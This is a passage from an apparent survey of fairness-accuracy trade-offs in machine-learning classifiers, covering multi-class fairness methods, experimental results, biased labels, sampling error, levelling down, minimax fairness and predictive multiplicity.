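where $f_i(x)$ is the model's probability for class $i$. For parity, the weight $M^g_{yi}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, plus the group's correction for each class and a constant that keeps all the weights positive.

With the clinic's multipliers and a constant of 0.2, a high-need patient in group C has weights of 0.35 for low need, 0.20 for medium and 1.05 for high. A high-need patient in group A has weights of 0.05, 0.20 and 1.35. The model therefore learns to predict high need slightly less readily for people who resemble members of C. It needs each person's group only during training. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model minimising this loss ranks the classes in the same order as the corrected scores. During training, the algorithm alternates between improving the model and updating the multipliers.

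### What the experiments found

Alghamdi and colleagues tested FairProjection on ENEM, a dataset of about 1.4 million students who took Brazil's national high school exam. The task was to predict each student's humanities score from 139 features, including socio-economic questionnaire answers such as whether the student had a computer. For the multi-class test, they used 50,000 students, divided the scores into five classes and reduced five racial categories to two groups.

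FairProjection greatly reduced mean equalised odds (MEO) and lost very little accuracy. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model alongside a second model that predicts people's groups from the first model's output, also lost little accuracy but reduced MEO less. The original classifier was right only 33.6% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, so these small losses may not carry over to a more accurate classifier.

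FairProjection's speed advantage is clearer. On the full dataset with two classes, it took 11.6 minutes, including training the original model, while reductions took 223.6 minutes. With the original model already trained, FairProjection took 1.6 minutes. Most of this speed came from processing many people's records in parallel on a graphics card, since a version without parallel processing took 25.3 minutes. Three other methods finished in 5 to 8 minutes, but each produced only one classifier instead of a range of trade-offs.

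Smaller two-class tests suggest that FairProjection's speed did not worsen its results. On data about American high school students, it cut MEO from 0.17 to 0.04 and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Across four datasets, FairProjection and reductions had the best and most consistent results. A method based on Hardt and colleagues' original approach had lower violations on two of the datasets, but its accuracy fell by four percentage points.

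Zhang and colleagues compared both versions of OptFair with seven other methods on four datasets:

- Adult is a set of more than 45,000 US census records, with two income classes and sex as the sensitive attribute.
- ENEM has five classes of exam score, with race as the sensitive attribute.
- ACSIncome contains 1.66 million more recent census records, with five income classes and five racial groups.
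- CelebA contains about 200,000 photos of celebrities. The researchers combined smiling or not with having a big nose or not to make four classes, and used age as the sensitive attribute.

The experiments used 60% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. OptFair generally had better trade-off curves than its competitors, and its advantage was larger for in-processing. Training for equalised odds raised accuracy on the Adult dataset. A fairness limit can happen to improve an imperfect model by changing its training, although it cannot raise the best possible accuracy.

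Zhang and colleagues also tested whether OptFair needs to randomise. Under a very strict parity limit of 0.001, they compared the randomised classifiers with deterministic versions, which always give the same person the same label. In post-processing, the deterministic version picks the class with the highest probability. In in-processing, it fixes the weights on the fairness constraints at their average and trains one final model.

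| Dataset | In-processing, random | In-processing, deterministic | Post-processing, random | Post-processing, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.82%, 0.0046 | 82.74%, 0.0042 | 83.16%, 0.0054 | 83.25%, 0.0065 |
| ENEM | 29.58%, 0.0187 | 29.45%, 0.0293 | 27.52%, 0.0057 | 27.65%, 0.0074 |
| ACSIncome | 46.99%, 0.0259 | 47.13%, 0.0332 | 44.31%, 0.0553 | 44.42%, 0.0586 |
| CelebA | 71.51%, 0.0160 | 72.41%, 0.0169 | 73.83%, 0.0171 | 73.96%, 0.0183 |

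Each cell gives the accuracy and the measured violation. Removing the randomness changed accuracy by less than one percentage point and raised the violation in seven of the eight comparisons, by at most about 0.01. A hospital that wants identical patients to receive identical labels might accept this increase. But random choices can matter much more when many people have the same scores, as in Agarwal and Deshpande's example.

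The table also shows that setting a limit does not guarantee that a classifier will meet it on new data. Every measured violation was 4 to 59 times the 0.001 limit. Chance is unlikely to explain this on ACSIncome, which is large enough for more than 600,000 test cases. For post-processing, a more plausible cause is error in the estimated class and group probabilities. For in-processing, the theoretical guarantee is loose. With Zhang and colleagues' cap of 10 on the sum of the penalty weights, it allows the violation to exceed the limit by 0.10, plus further allowances for imperfect training and limited data.

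Controlling the balance gets harder as the number of classes and groups grows. Zhang and colleagues combined more of CelebA's attributes to create larger problems and set a limit of 0.05 on equalised odds.

| Groups and classes | Ordinary training | OptFair, in-processing | OptFair, post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 4 classes | 75.8%, 0.15 | 75.2%, 0.06 | 75.2%, 0.06 |
| 4 groups, 8 classes | 63.5%, 0.44 | 58.5%, 0.09 | 60.9%, 0.08 |
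| 8 groups, 16 classes | 56.3%, 0.71 | 48.9%, 0.35 | 46.4%, 0.26 |

In the smallest problem, OptFair came close to the limit on unfairness and lost about half a percentage point of accuracy. In the largest, it lost seven to ten points, and the violation was still five to seven times the limit. Equalised odds involves 2,048 group rates in that problem, and some combinations of group and true class probably contain few photos.

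Combining in-processing with post-processing rarely helped. Zhang and colleagues trained models on ENEM and ACSIncome with in-processing until the fairness violation fell below a set level, then switched to post-processing. The combination usually performed between the two methods used alone. They explain that post-processing adjusts only the outputs and cannot correct biases in what the model has learned. Another possible reason is that post-processing needs accurate class probabilities, and a model trained with fairness penalties no longer estimates them. The finding weakens Boubekraoui and colleagues' suggestion that adding post-processing to a method like GEG could make a model fairer still.

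Boubekraoui and colleagues tested GEG with logistic regression on seven datasets, which had three to six classes but only two groups each. They repeated each test on ten splits of the data. The effect on accuracy differed between datasets. On law school data, training for parity cut the parity gap between men and women from 0.083 to 0.018, while accuracy rose slightly from 66.6% to 67.3%. On data about crime in US communities, it cut the gap between racial groups from 0.38 to 0.19, but accuracy fell from 47.4% to 34.3%. Training for equalised odds on the crime data changed both measures less, giving a parity gap of 0.30 and an accuracy of 44.7%.

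GEG enforces full equalised odds during training, but its evaluation used less strict measures. One compares only the diagonals of the rate matrices. Another adds the difference in true positive rates to the difference in false positive rates, so differences of 0.2 and −0.2 cancel out.

Boubekraoui and colleagues also found that GEG easily beat Putzel and Lee's post-processing method. On data about the contraceptive choices of 1,473 women, the unadjusted model had an accuracy of 60.6% and an equal opportunity gap of 0.22. Putzel and Lee's method lowered accuracy to 38.4% and widened the gap to 0.69. Since the method is designed to close that gap, the result could reflect a faulty implementation or the difficulty of estimating many rates from so few people. The result is therefore weak evidence against post-processing in general.

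### Which method suits which deployment?

| Method | Retraining | Group needed at prediction? | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | None | Yes | Parity |
| FairProjection | None | No | Parity, equalised odds |
| LinearPost | None | No | Parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds |
| OptFair, post-processing | None | No | Parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds |
| Reductions (two classes) | Many times | No | Parity, equalised odds |
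| GEG | Many times | No | Parity, equalised odds, or both |
| OptFair, in-processing | One run per limit | No | Parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds |

All these methods need group data to learn the corrections. Post-processing methods that work without a person's group at prediction time also need a model that estimates the group from the person's features. A hospital might be unable or unwilling to run such a model on its patients. In-processing doesn't require one because the finished classifier uses only the ordinary features, although it may still have learned to treat features associated with a group differently.

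Small models are quick to retrain. GEG increased the training time of a logistic regression on a laptop from about 2 seconds to between 6 and 10 seconds, and predictions were no slower. Training many versions of a large model may be too expensive, and it is impossible for a closed model.

The evidence is mixed on whether in-processing or post-processing gives the better balance. Xian and Zhao cite theoretical examples in which post-processing does worse because the original model is too simple to estimate the true probabilities. They also cite Cruz and Hardt's study of real data, in which post-processing did better. Yang, Huang and Chang found that their in-processing method often beat their post-processing one, especially on the small COMPAS dataset. In the OptFair test with a limit of 0.001, in-processing was more accurate than post-processing on ENEM and ACSIncome but less accurate on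 Adult and CelebA.

The same limit can also mean different things in different methods. With α = 0.10, LinearPost lets two groups' shares of a label differ by up to 0.10. OptFair compares each group with the overall share, so two groups can differ by up to 0.20 if one is above the overall share and the other below. FairProjection uses ratios, so for a label that a third of patients receive, it lets the groups' average probabilities differ by at most 0.067. A designer who switches methods without converting the limit could double the permitted gap.

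Post-processing lets a designer try several limits on one trained model with little extra computation, whereas in-processing usually requires new training for each limit. With either approach, the designer should measure the violation on data not used to build the classifier. If the violation is too high, the designer can aim for a stricter limit than required, as Hou and Zhang do.

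## How large is the trade-off in real data, and how well can it be measured?

Estimates of how much accuracy classifiers lose in practice when they are made fairer range from zero to more than ten percentage points. Some of this variation reflects real differences between tasks, and some comes from researchers' choices of baselines, labels and test samples.

### Public services with limited places

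Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no loss in four problems where an organisation can help only some of the cases that need it:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- Housing inspectors in San Jose, California, wanted to find the apartment buildings most likely to have serious safety violations.
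- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support the students most likely to drop out, and the study selected 10,000 of them.
- The fourth problem used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for US schools, to pick 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their funding goal.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that had the problem, and fairness by comparing recall, the share of a group's true cases that the programme reached. In the jail problem, the unadjusted models' recall was 50% higher for white people than for others, and in the student problem the disparity reached 250%. The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off, so that recall was equal and the list stayed the same length. On later data, this greatly reduced the disparities and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems.

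The loss can be this small because the people swapped in can have almost the same risk as those they replace. Suppose the county replaces 50 of its 500 people with 50 people from another group who are each two percentage points less likely to return to jail. It can expect to reach one fewer person who would have returned, so precision falls by 0.2 percentage points. The loss is larger if the replacements have a much lower risk, which Rodolfa and colleagues expect when a programme has places for many more people or when the features predict the outcome much less well for one group.

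Their result doesn't transfer directly to triage, where every patient gets one of several labels. It also concerns equal recall, which, unlike demographic parity, allows groups with greater need to receive more help.

### Benchmarks with more groups or classes

The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on the method. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods on six datasets with two classes each. In one task, predicting who has public health insurance from 1.1 million US census records, the unadjusted model was 78.8% accurate. The strictest limit required each group's rate of positive predictions to be within 10% of the overall rate, for sex, age and race separately. A method that sets a threshold for each group met this limit with 77.5% accuracy, a loss of 1.3 percentage points. The reductions approach met it with 49.6% accuracy, a loss of 29 points. The other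 eight methods never met it at the settings tested.

The ranking changed when Defrance and colleagues evaluated the models' scores instead of their final decisions. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen person with public insurance scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it. This was 81.2% for the unadjusted model. One training penalty kept it at 81.2% under every limit, while the group thresholds, which are designed for decisions, lowered it to 70% or less.

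For problems with several classes, Boubekraoui and colleagues found little loss overall on their seven datasets. They scored each model by a weighted sum of predictive performance and fairness, with λ as the weight on fairness. Averaged over the datasets, the unadjusted model scored higher than the version trained for parity only when λ was below about 0.17, and higher than the version trained for equalised odds only when λ was close to zero. Performance fell on the crime data and, to a lesser extent, on the obesity data. The researchers suggest this is because these datasets have the most classes, but two datasets are too few to separate the effect of the number of classes from the effects of other differences.

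In 19 of 21 comparisons, at least one fairness-trained version beat the unadjusted model on both accuracy and fairness. A fairness limit cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, so the unadjusted model, a logistic regression with default settings, probably had room for improvement.

The accuracy loss can be larger. On a multi-class task built from celebrity photos, *MIFair* reports that the strongest setting cut the parity violation by 96% and reduced accuracy by 9.1%.

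### Vision models

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, avoided weak baselines by tuning ordinary training as carefully as the fairness methods. They used seven image datasets, including FairFace, in which the model sorts photos of men and women into seven ethnic categories. Most fairness methods did not reliably beat the tuned baseline when judged on both accuracy and fairness.

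The table gives some of their results for men and women. Higher fairness scores are fairer. GapReg and MCDP add a penalty for group differences during training, while SFID adjusts CLIP, an older pretrained model that matches images with text. The CelebA task is to recognise wavy hair.

| Dataset and method | Classes | Fairness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, GapReg | 2 | Equalised odds, 81.9 to 93.9 | 86.6% to 85.6% |
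| CelebA, MCDP | 2 | Parity, 67.2 to 93.1 | 86.6% to 80.3% |
| CelebA, CLIP with SFID | 2 | Parity, 81.3 to 93.2 | 74.1% to 72.1% |
| FairFace, MCDP | 7 | Parity, 97.6 to 98.5 | 66.8% to 66.1% |
| FairFace, CLIP with SFID | 7 | Parity, 98.4 to 98.5 | 57.4% to 52.7% |

The FairFace models were already close to parity, so these results give little evidence of how much accuracy is lost by closing a large gap with seven classes. Tan and colleagues also used accuracy in each group to choose which version of each trained model to report, so another version might have balanced parity and accuracy better.

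They recommend random changes to the training images, such as rotations, to improve fairness without losing accuracy. These changes raised overall performance on all seven datasets but widened the performance gap between groups on five of them. On FairFace, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.4%, and the gap between men and women grew from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

Large pretrained models were not reliably fairer. Without training on FairFace, Qwen2.5-VL 72B was 65.6% accurate with a gap of 1.8 points, and Llama 4 Scout was 56.5% accurate with a gap of 6.4. The gap did not shrink steadily with model size either. Averaged over datasets, the gap for Gemma 3 was 10.5 points in the smallest version, 2.1 in the middle one and 3.2 in the largest. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

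### When the labels are biased

All these losses are relative to recorded labels. If the records reflect unfair decisions, a fairer classifier can lose measured accuracy by being right.

Suppose 70% of a firm's applicants belong to one group and 30% to a second. Half of each group pass a test. In both groups, 90% of those who pass are suited to the job, as are 10% of those who fail. But past managers wrongly marked a random half of the second group's suited applicants as unsuited. As a result, only 45% of the second group's passers are labelled suited, so a classifier trained to maximize accuracy on these labels rejects the whole group.

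| Rule | Error against the labels | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the first group's passers | 14.5% | 22% |
| Accept everyone who passes | 16% | 10% |

The second rule satisfies both parity and equal opportunity. Its accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points when measured against the labels, but its true accuracy rises by 12 points.

The firm could find this rule without knowing about the bias. Blum and Stangl, in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), proved that, under certain conditions, the most accurate classifier with equal opportunity on biased data is also the most accurate one on the true data. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, showed that these conditions are exact. If managers mislabel only suited applicants and nobody is missing from the data, the conditions reduce to

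$$(1-r)(1-2\delta) + r\big[(1-\delta)(1-2\nu) - \delta\big] > 0$$

Here $r$ is the second group's share of applicants, $\delta$ is the true error of the best rule, and $\nu$ is the share of the second group's suited applicants whom managers mislabel. With $r = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.5$, the left-hand side is 0.53. It would still be positive with $\nu = 0.9$. Equal opportunity works here because it ties the second group's treatment to the first group's. A classifier that rejected everyone in the second group would also have to reject everyone in the first, whose labels are correct.

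Wick, Panda and Tristan showed the same reversal in simulations in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They took the COMPAS data, treated recorded reoffending as the truth, selected test cases so that the groups had equal reoffending rates, and then added biased labels. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels and more accurate when measured against the original ones.

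Defrance and colleagues studied the trade-off without simulated labels, using data on 856 secondary school students that include both the students' actual results and other people's guesses about them. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, and few others have both kinds of label.

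Bias can also enter through the features. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) considers data whose labels are correct but whose features are noisier for one group, which makes that group's two classes harder to tell apart. A test score, for example, might reflect ability less well for students who had worse schooling. Dutta and colleagues prove that the trade-off disappears on some "ideal" distribution of the features, where the same classifier is both fair and as accurate as possible, and argue that researchers should measure accuracy on such a distribution. They also derive conditions under which collecting more features would reduce the trade-off in the real data.

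### When the differences are real

Dutta and colleagues prove that an ideal distribution exists, but they don't show that it describes the real population. A trade-off can remain even when every label is correct, because the groups may truly differ. In the three-group clinic, the records are perfect, yet exact parity raises the error rate by 13.3 percentage points.

The arguments from label bias depend on assuming that the groups have equal true rates. Blum and Stangl make this assumption but acknowledge that it may be unrealistic in some settings, and Sharma and Deshpande make it for their main recovery results. Wick and colleagues also tested COMPAS without equalising the groups' rates. Enforcing parity then lowered accuracy even when measured against the labels they treated as true, and raised it only after they had added enough label bias.

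This reply applies less to equalised odds and equal opportunity because they allow groups to have different true rates, but they can still reduce accuracy when prediction is imperfect.

Biased labels alone are not enough to determine how much of a difference between groups is real. A hospital that suspects bias in its intensive care admissions could check its results against an outcome that depends less on staff decisions, such as death. But the needed outcome is often missing for part of the population. A bank, for example, sees repayment only from people it lent to. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show how to bound the frontier in such cases for certain measures of loss. They can estimate the frontier itself, rather than just bounds on it, if recorded features explain who was selected and everyone had some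 chance of selection.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a gap measured on a test sample differs from the gap in the population. Suppose the true positive rate is 0.8 in two groups, and the sample contains 200 people of the relevant class from each. The 95% margin of error for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.08$$

A classifier that treats the groups identically could easily show a gap of 0.05. To reduce the margin of error to 0.05, an auditor needs about 490 people per group. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives similar large-sample confidence intervals for the ratio of two groups' acceptance rates.

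These counts include only people whose true class is the one in question. In the clinic, only 20% of group A has high need, so the auditor would need about 2,450 patients from A to get 490 with high need.

Collecting more data on a large group barely reduces the margin when the other group is small. With 2,000 people from one group and 50 from the other, the margin is 0.11, and it would stay at 0.11 no matter how many people the auditor added to the larger group.

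### Why the largest gap is overstated

Random error also tends to inflate the measured fairness violation when the violation is the largest of many gaps, because the largest measured gap is often one that came out too large by chance. Suppose the true positive rate is 0.8 in every group, so that the true violation is zero, and the sample has 200 relevant people per group. On average, the largest measured gap would be as follows.

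| Number of groups | Average largest gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.09 |

Comparing more classes raises the figure further. With three groups and three classes, the largest gap in true positive rates would average about 0.07. An auditor who adds intersectional groups will therefore measure more unfairness even if none exists, both because there are more groups to compare and because the new groups are smaller. Averaging the absolute gaps instead of taking the largest keeps the figure at about 0.03 however many groups there are, but it does not remove the bias, because absolute differences cannot cancel out.

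One solution is to use half of the sample to find the largest gap and the other half to measure it. Another is to widen the margins of error so that they hold for all comparisons at once. For the clinic's 18 differences, a standard correction widens a margin of 0.08 to about 0.12.

Selecting a model by its results on a small group causes a similar problem. In the jail study, Rodolfa and colleagues also tried the best model for each racial group separately. Hispanic people made up only 11% of the population, so the model that looked best for them did so partly by chance. The researchers think this made them overestimate its precision and reserve too few places for Hispanic people, whose recall then fell short on later data. When they resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, the approach worked about as well as a single model.

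Tan and colleagues found that luck in model selection can make a method look much better than it is. A method called DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, improved performance for both groups on all seven datasets when measured on the data used to select models, but on only two when measured on the test data.

### Confidence bands for a whole curve

A designer who uses a plotted curve to choose a balance between accuracy and fairness needs to know how uncertain the whole curve is. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) build an uncertainty band around the lowest fairness violation possible at each level of accuracy.

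They first train one network that takes the weight on the fairness penalty as an extra input. They train it on many different weights, so the designer can later trace the curve by changing that input. This approach took about 105 minutes in their experiments, whereas training a separate model for each of 40 weights took about 100 minutes per model.

The upper edge of the band comes from data held out from training. For each weight, the method calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy and an upper bound on its violation, each with 97.5% confidence. Suppose the network classifies 82% of 2,000 held-out cases correctly. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution, gives a margin of 3 percentage points, so accuracy is at least 79%. If the upper bound on the violation is 0.11, the designer can be 95% confident that a violation of 0.11 or less is possible at 79% accuracy. This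 guarantee holds even if the network is poorly trained.

The lower edge is harder to establish, because training a model can show that a given violation is achievable but not that a smaller one is impossible. Taufiq and colleagues subtract an allowance for how far the network might be from the best model. To estimate this allowance, they train a few ordinary models separately and lower the edge if any of them beats the network's curve. With two extra models, this moved the edge for 2 of 12 curves. The check is useful, but the edge could still be too high if all the models share a weakness.

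Tests of the bands used census records, COMPAS, celebrity photos and online comments, with two classes in each case. About 45% of the results from adversarial training lay above the upper edge, compared with 21% from reductions and 2% from models trained separately with a simple penalty. Much of the accuracy lost in such comparisons is therefore avoidable. No method had more than 3% of its results below the lower edge.

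The 95% confidence applies to one point on the curve at a time, so confidence that the band contains the whole curve is lower. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) instead treats the curve as part of the boundary of a convex set. It estimates how far the set extends in every direction, which is the same as finding the best weighted total for every set of weights. Because it also derives how the errors in these estimates vary together, researchers can test claims about the whole curve and estimate how far an existing algorithm is from the curve's fairest point.

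A designer could extend the method of Taufiq and colleagues to several classes and groups, since it needs only a bound on accuracy and a bound on the violation. But if the violation is the largest gap, its bound must hold for every comparison at once. With 200 patients for each class and group, the clinic's upper bound could lie about 0.12 above the measured violation, and that margin alone would exceed a fairness limit of 0.10.

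## Who can be worse off when both scores look good?

Accuracy is an average over everyone, and a fairness violation measures only the differences between groups. A classifier can therefore score well on both and still leave some people worse off than necessary.

### Closing a gap by doing worse

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the clinic recognises 90% of group A's high-need patients, 80% of B's and 60% of C's. Also suppose that A, B and C make up 20%, 30% and 50% of high-need patients, and that the clinic treats the groups alike in every other respect. It can change the gap of 0.30 between A and C in several ways.

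| Option | A | B | C | Largest gap | All high-need patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 90% | 80% | 60% | 0.30 | 72% |
| Lower A and B to C's rate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| Meet in the middle | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| Require at least 70% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 0.20 | 77% |
| Raise everyone to A's rate | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |

Lowering the rates for groups A and B to group C's rate removes the violation without helping anyone. The clinic misses another 120 of every 1,000 high-need patients. Accuracy falls by only four percentage points because high-need patients are a third of the total. A designer who looked only at accuracy and the violation might therefore think this a good trade-off.

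Philosophers call this levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term for making a better-served group worse off when the loss helps no one else. They argue that fairness methods routinely do this because the methods look for the most accurate classifier with equal rates. Relabelling borderline patients reduces accuracy the least, so a method will relabel some in C to raise its rate and some in A to lower its rate. Raising C's rate all the way to 90% would mean labelling many C patients "high need" when they probably aren't.

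Equalizing the groups' rates at a middle value helps C, but C does just as well if the clinic requires a rate of at least 70% in every group. The losses to A and B therefore only narrow the gap.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory code for Fairlearn on US census data, with slightly larger decision trees. They required men and women to have equal rates of positive predictions, then equal true positive rates, then equal true negative rates. Each time one sex gained and the other lost. Men lost in the first two runs and women in the third. A method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit produced the same pattern. These runs alone don't prove that the losses were unnecessary. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite Zietlow and co-authors, who found that most fairness methods for image recognition narrowed gaps in recall by lowering average recall in every group. Baumann (2025), in *On the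 Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies fairness constraints that leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

Papers usually report only the difference between the groups' rates, which hides who is worse off. Reporting each group's rate would show this without extra computation.

As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose **minimum rate constraints**, which set a floor for every group and ignore gaps above it. On the census data, raising the floor for positive predictions increased women's rate to match men's without lowering men's. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did. A lower floor gave women the same rate as ordinary parity, left men's rate unchanged and lost less accuracy, but part of the gap remained. The frontiers used in this comparison come from the training data, so they are weak evidence of performance on new cases.

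Floors are harder to use with several classes. Across the clinic's groups, the highest shares are 0.5 for low need, 0.4 for medium and 0.5 for high, which add up to 1.4. Each group's own shares must add up to 1, so no group can match the highest share for every label. The designer has to decide which rates deserve a floor, and in triage the obvious choice is the rate of recognizing high need. Floors can also require more resources. If the number of urgent beds is fixed, a bed for a patient in C may have to come from A or B, and that group's loss then does help a patient in C.

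Strict egalitarians defend levelling down because they hold that equality is good in itself, even if no one benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues reject this view for medical screening but accept that levelling down can be useful as temporary pressure. They give the example of Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. The county did this deliberately and for a purpose, whereas a fairness method levels down without anyone deciding that it should.

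### Improving the worst-served group first

**Minimax fairness** drops the comparison between groups altogether. The designer picks the classifier $f$ whose highest group error is as low as possible:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \text{err}_g(f)$$

Minimax fairness resembles John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. If the classifier is attribute-aware and can use a separate rule for each group, minimax fairness doesn't reduce accuracy, because the most accurate classifier already minimises every group's error. Conflict between accuracy and minimax fairness arises when groups have to share a rule.

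Suppose the clinic must choose between two attribute-blind models for three groups of equal size. The first has error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% for A, B and C, and the second has 22%, 24% and 28%. Under minimax fairness, the clinic chooses the second, which more than doubles A's error rate to reduce C's by two percentage points. The average error rises from 20% to 24.7%. A group whose needs are inherently hard to predict can therefore determine the choice of model for everyone, even if that model helps the group very little.

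Dentcheva and Tian describe a compromise measure that combines the average risk over all groups with the average risk over the worst-off fraction of them. If that fraction is a third, the clinic would minimise (1 − κ) × average error + κ × highest error, and it would switch to the second model only when κ exceeded 0.70.

Minimax fairness also doesn't rule out levelling down, although it never rewards it. If no model can get group C's error rate below 30%, a model with a 30% error rate for every group ties with one whose error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. To break the tie, the designer needs another rule, such as minimising the next-highest error rate. The highest measured error rate, like the largest measured gap, can be partly due to chance.

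### Same scores, different people

Individuals can also lose out by chance, depending on which model a developer deploys. The three-group clinic has only one perfect classifier, but many classifiers achieve exact parity at the lowest error rate possible under parity, 13.3%. In the solution given earlier, the clinic relabels two fifths of A's low-need patients, half of them as medium need and half as high. Choosing a different two fifths would give the same scores, because the features contain no other relevant information.

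If two designers each made this choice at random, their classifiers would disagree about 56% of A's low-need patients and 56% of C's high-need patients. The two classifiers would have identical accuracy and no violation, but they would give different labels to almost 19% of all patients.

Researchers call such disagreement between equally good models **predictive multiplicity**. In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tested whether fairness methods increase it. They used ENEM exam data on 50,000 students, with two classes of score and two racial groups. For each original model, they trained ten versions that differed only in the random seed (the number that starts the random steps in training), then applied several fairness methods to each version.

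The methods did very well on the usual measures. Mean equalised odds (MEO) fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But with two of the methods, including reductions, scores varied much more between seeds for half of the students and less for the other half. In one of the paper's tests on student performance, the fairer models agreed on roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was little better than a coin flip.

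Part of such an increase could be an artefact, because some fairness methods output a plain yes or no, which varies more between models than a probability does. Long and colleagues therefore converted the original models' scores to yes or no as well. Among the students whose predictions varied at all, the most common pattern was no variation under the original models and a good deal under the fairer ones. Loosening the fairness limit had little effect on the variation. The choice of method mattered more. With one called leveraging, the ten models agreed on the predictions for 90% of students.

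Long and colleagues use a simple case to explain why an extra requirement leaves more classifiers to choose from. In their example, a classifier accepts everyone above a threshold. The most accurate threshold has an MEO of 0.15, so if the limit is 0.10, the designer has to move it. Moving it up or down gives equally accurate and equally fair classifiers. The one with the lower threshold accepts people who fall between the two thresholds, and the other rejects them.

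In theory, equally accurate models can disagree about every person. If each of ten models is wrong about a different tenth of every group, all are 90% accurate in every group, yet every person gets a wrong label from one of them. Long and colleagues prove that such sets of models can exist even when the fairness criterion holds exactly. Still, nine of the ten models in this example are right about any given person. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the problem depends on how far the models' predictions overlap, and that it may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests.

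The fairness violation can also depend on the seed. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites work by Ganesh and co-authors, who found that the violation varied substantially between training runs. A developer could train many models and report only the one with the lowest violation.

The remedy that Long and colleagues propose is to average the scores of many models. They prove that if two teams each average $n$ models, the chance that their scores for a given person differ by $d$ or more is at most

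$$4e^{-nd^2/2}$$

For a difference of 0.2, this bound exceeds 1 with 30 models, which makes it useless, and falls below 5% only with about 220 models. In experiments, averaging worked better than the bound guarantees. Averaging 30 models on ENEM, and 17 on data about American high school students, reduced the variation to that of the original models. MEO stayed at 0.06 or below, although an average of fair models isn't guaranteed to be fair.

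Training 30 versions of a large model takes a lot of computation, and a prediction made consistent by averaging can still be wrong. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines another approach, the Reconcile algorithm, which in theory resolves disagreements between competing models. The survey *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) supports the general view that fairness constraints can increase multiplicity and that averaging can often reduce it. Long and colleagues' experiments had only two classes and two groups, so it is unknown how much worse the problem gets with more classes or groups.

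Multiplicity can be useful if someone deliberately chooses among the classifiers with the same scores. When the clinic relabels C's high-need patients, it could look for further information that identifies the less severe cases and give the lower labels to those patients, without losing accuracy or parity.

### From error rates to consequences

Two groups can have the same error rates and fare very differently. Write $u^g_{ij}$ for the benefit to a member of group $g$ whose true class is $i$ of receiving label $j$. The group's average benefit is then

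$$U_g = \sum_i \pi^g_i \sum_j R^g_{ij}\, u^g_{ij}$$

Equalised odds constrains only the rates $R^g_{ij}$, so groups may still differ in their true class shares $\pi^g_i$ or in how much each outcome helps or hurts them.

Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, compare classifiers by how much people gain or lose from the decisions. In their loan experiments, an applicant gains 10 from a loan they repay, loses 5 from one they can't repay, and loses 1 if the bank refuses a loan they would have repaid. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another would repay, and in both groups the bank approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Equalised odds holds, but the first group's average benefit is much higher.

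| Policy | First group | Second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 6.04 | 3.40 | 2.64 |
| Refuse everyone | −0.80 | −0.50 | 0.30 |

Refusing everyone shrinks the gap between the two groups by almost 90% but makes both worse off. So measuring benefits instead of errors does not prevent levelling down if the designer still looks only at the gap.

The framework of Gupta and colleagues has three parties: the decision-maker (such as a bank), the people affected, and a "social planner" who judges how benefits are spread across groups. The planner can be egalitarian and minimise the differences in benefits between groups, or Rawlsian and maximise the benefit of the worst-off group. The researchers try many decision rules on one trained model and plot the frontier between the decision-maker's benefit and the planner's measure of fairness. The parties look at this frontier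 before they choose a rule.

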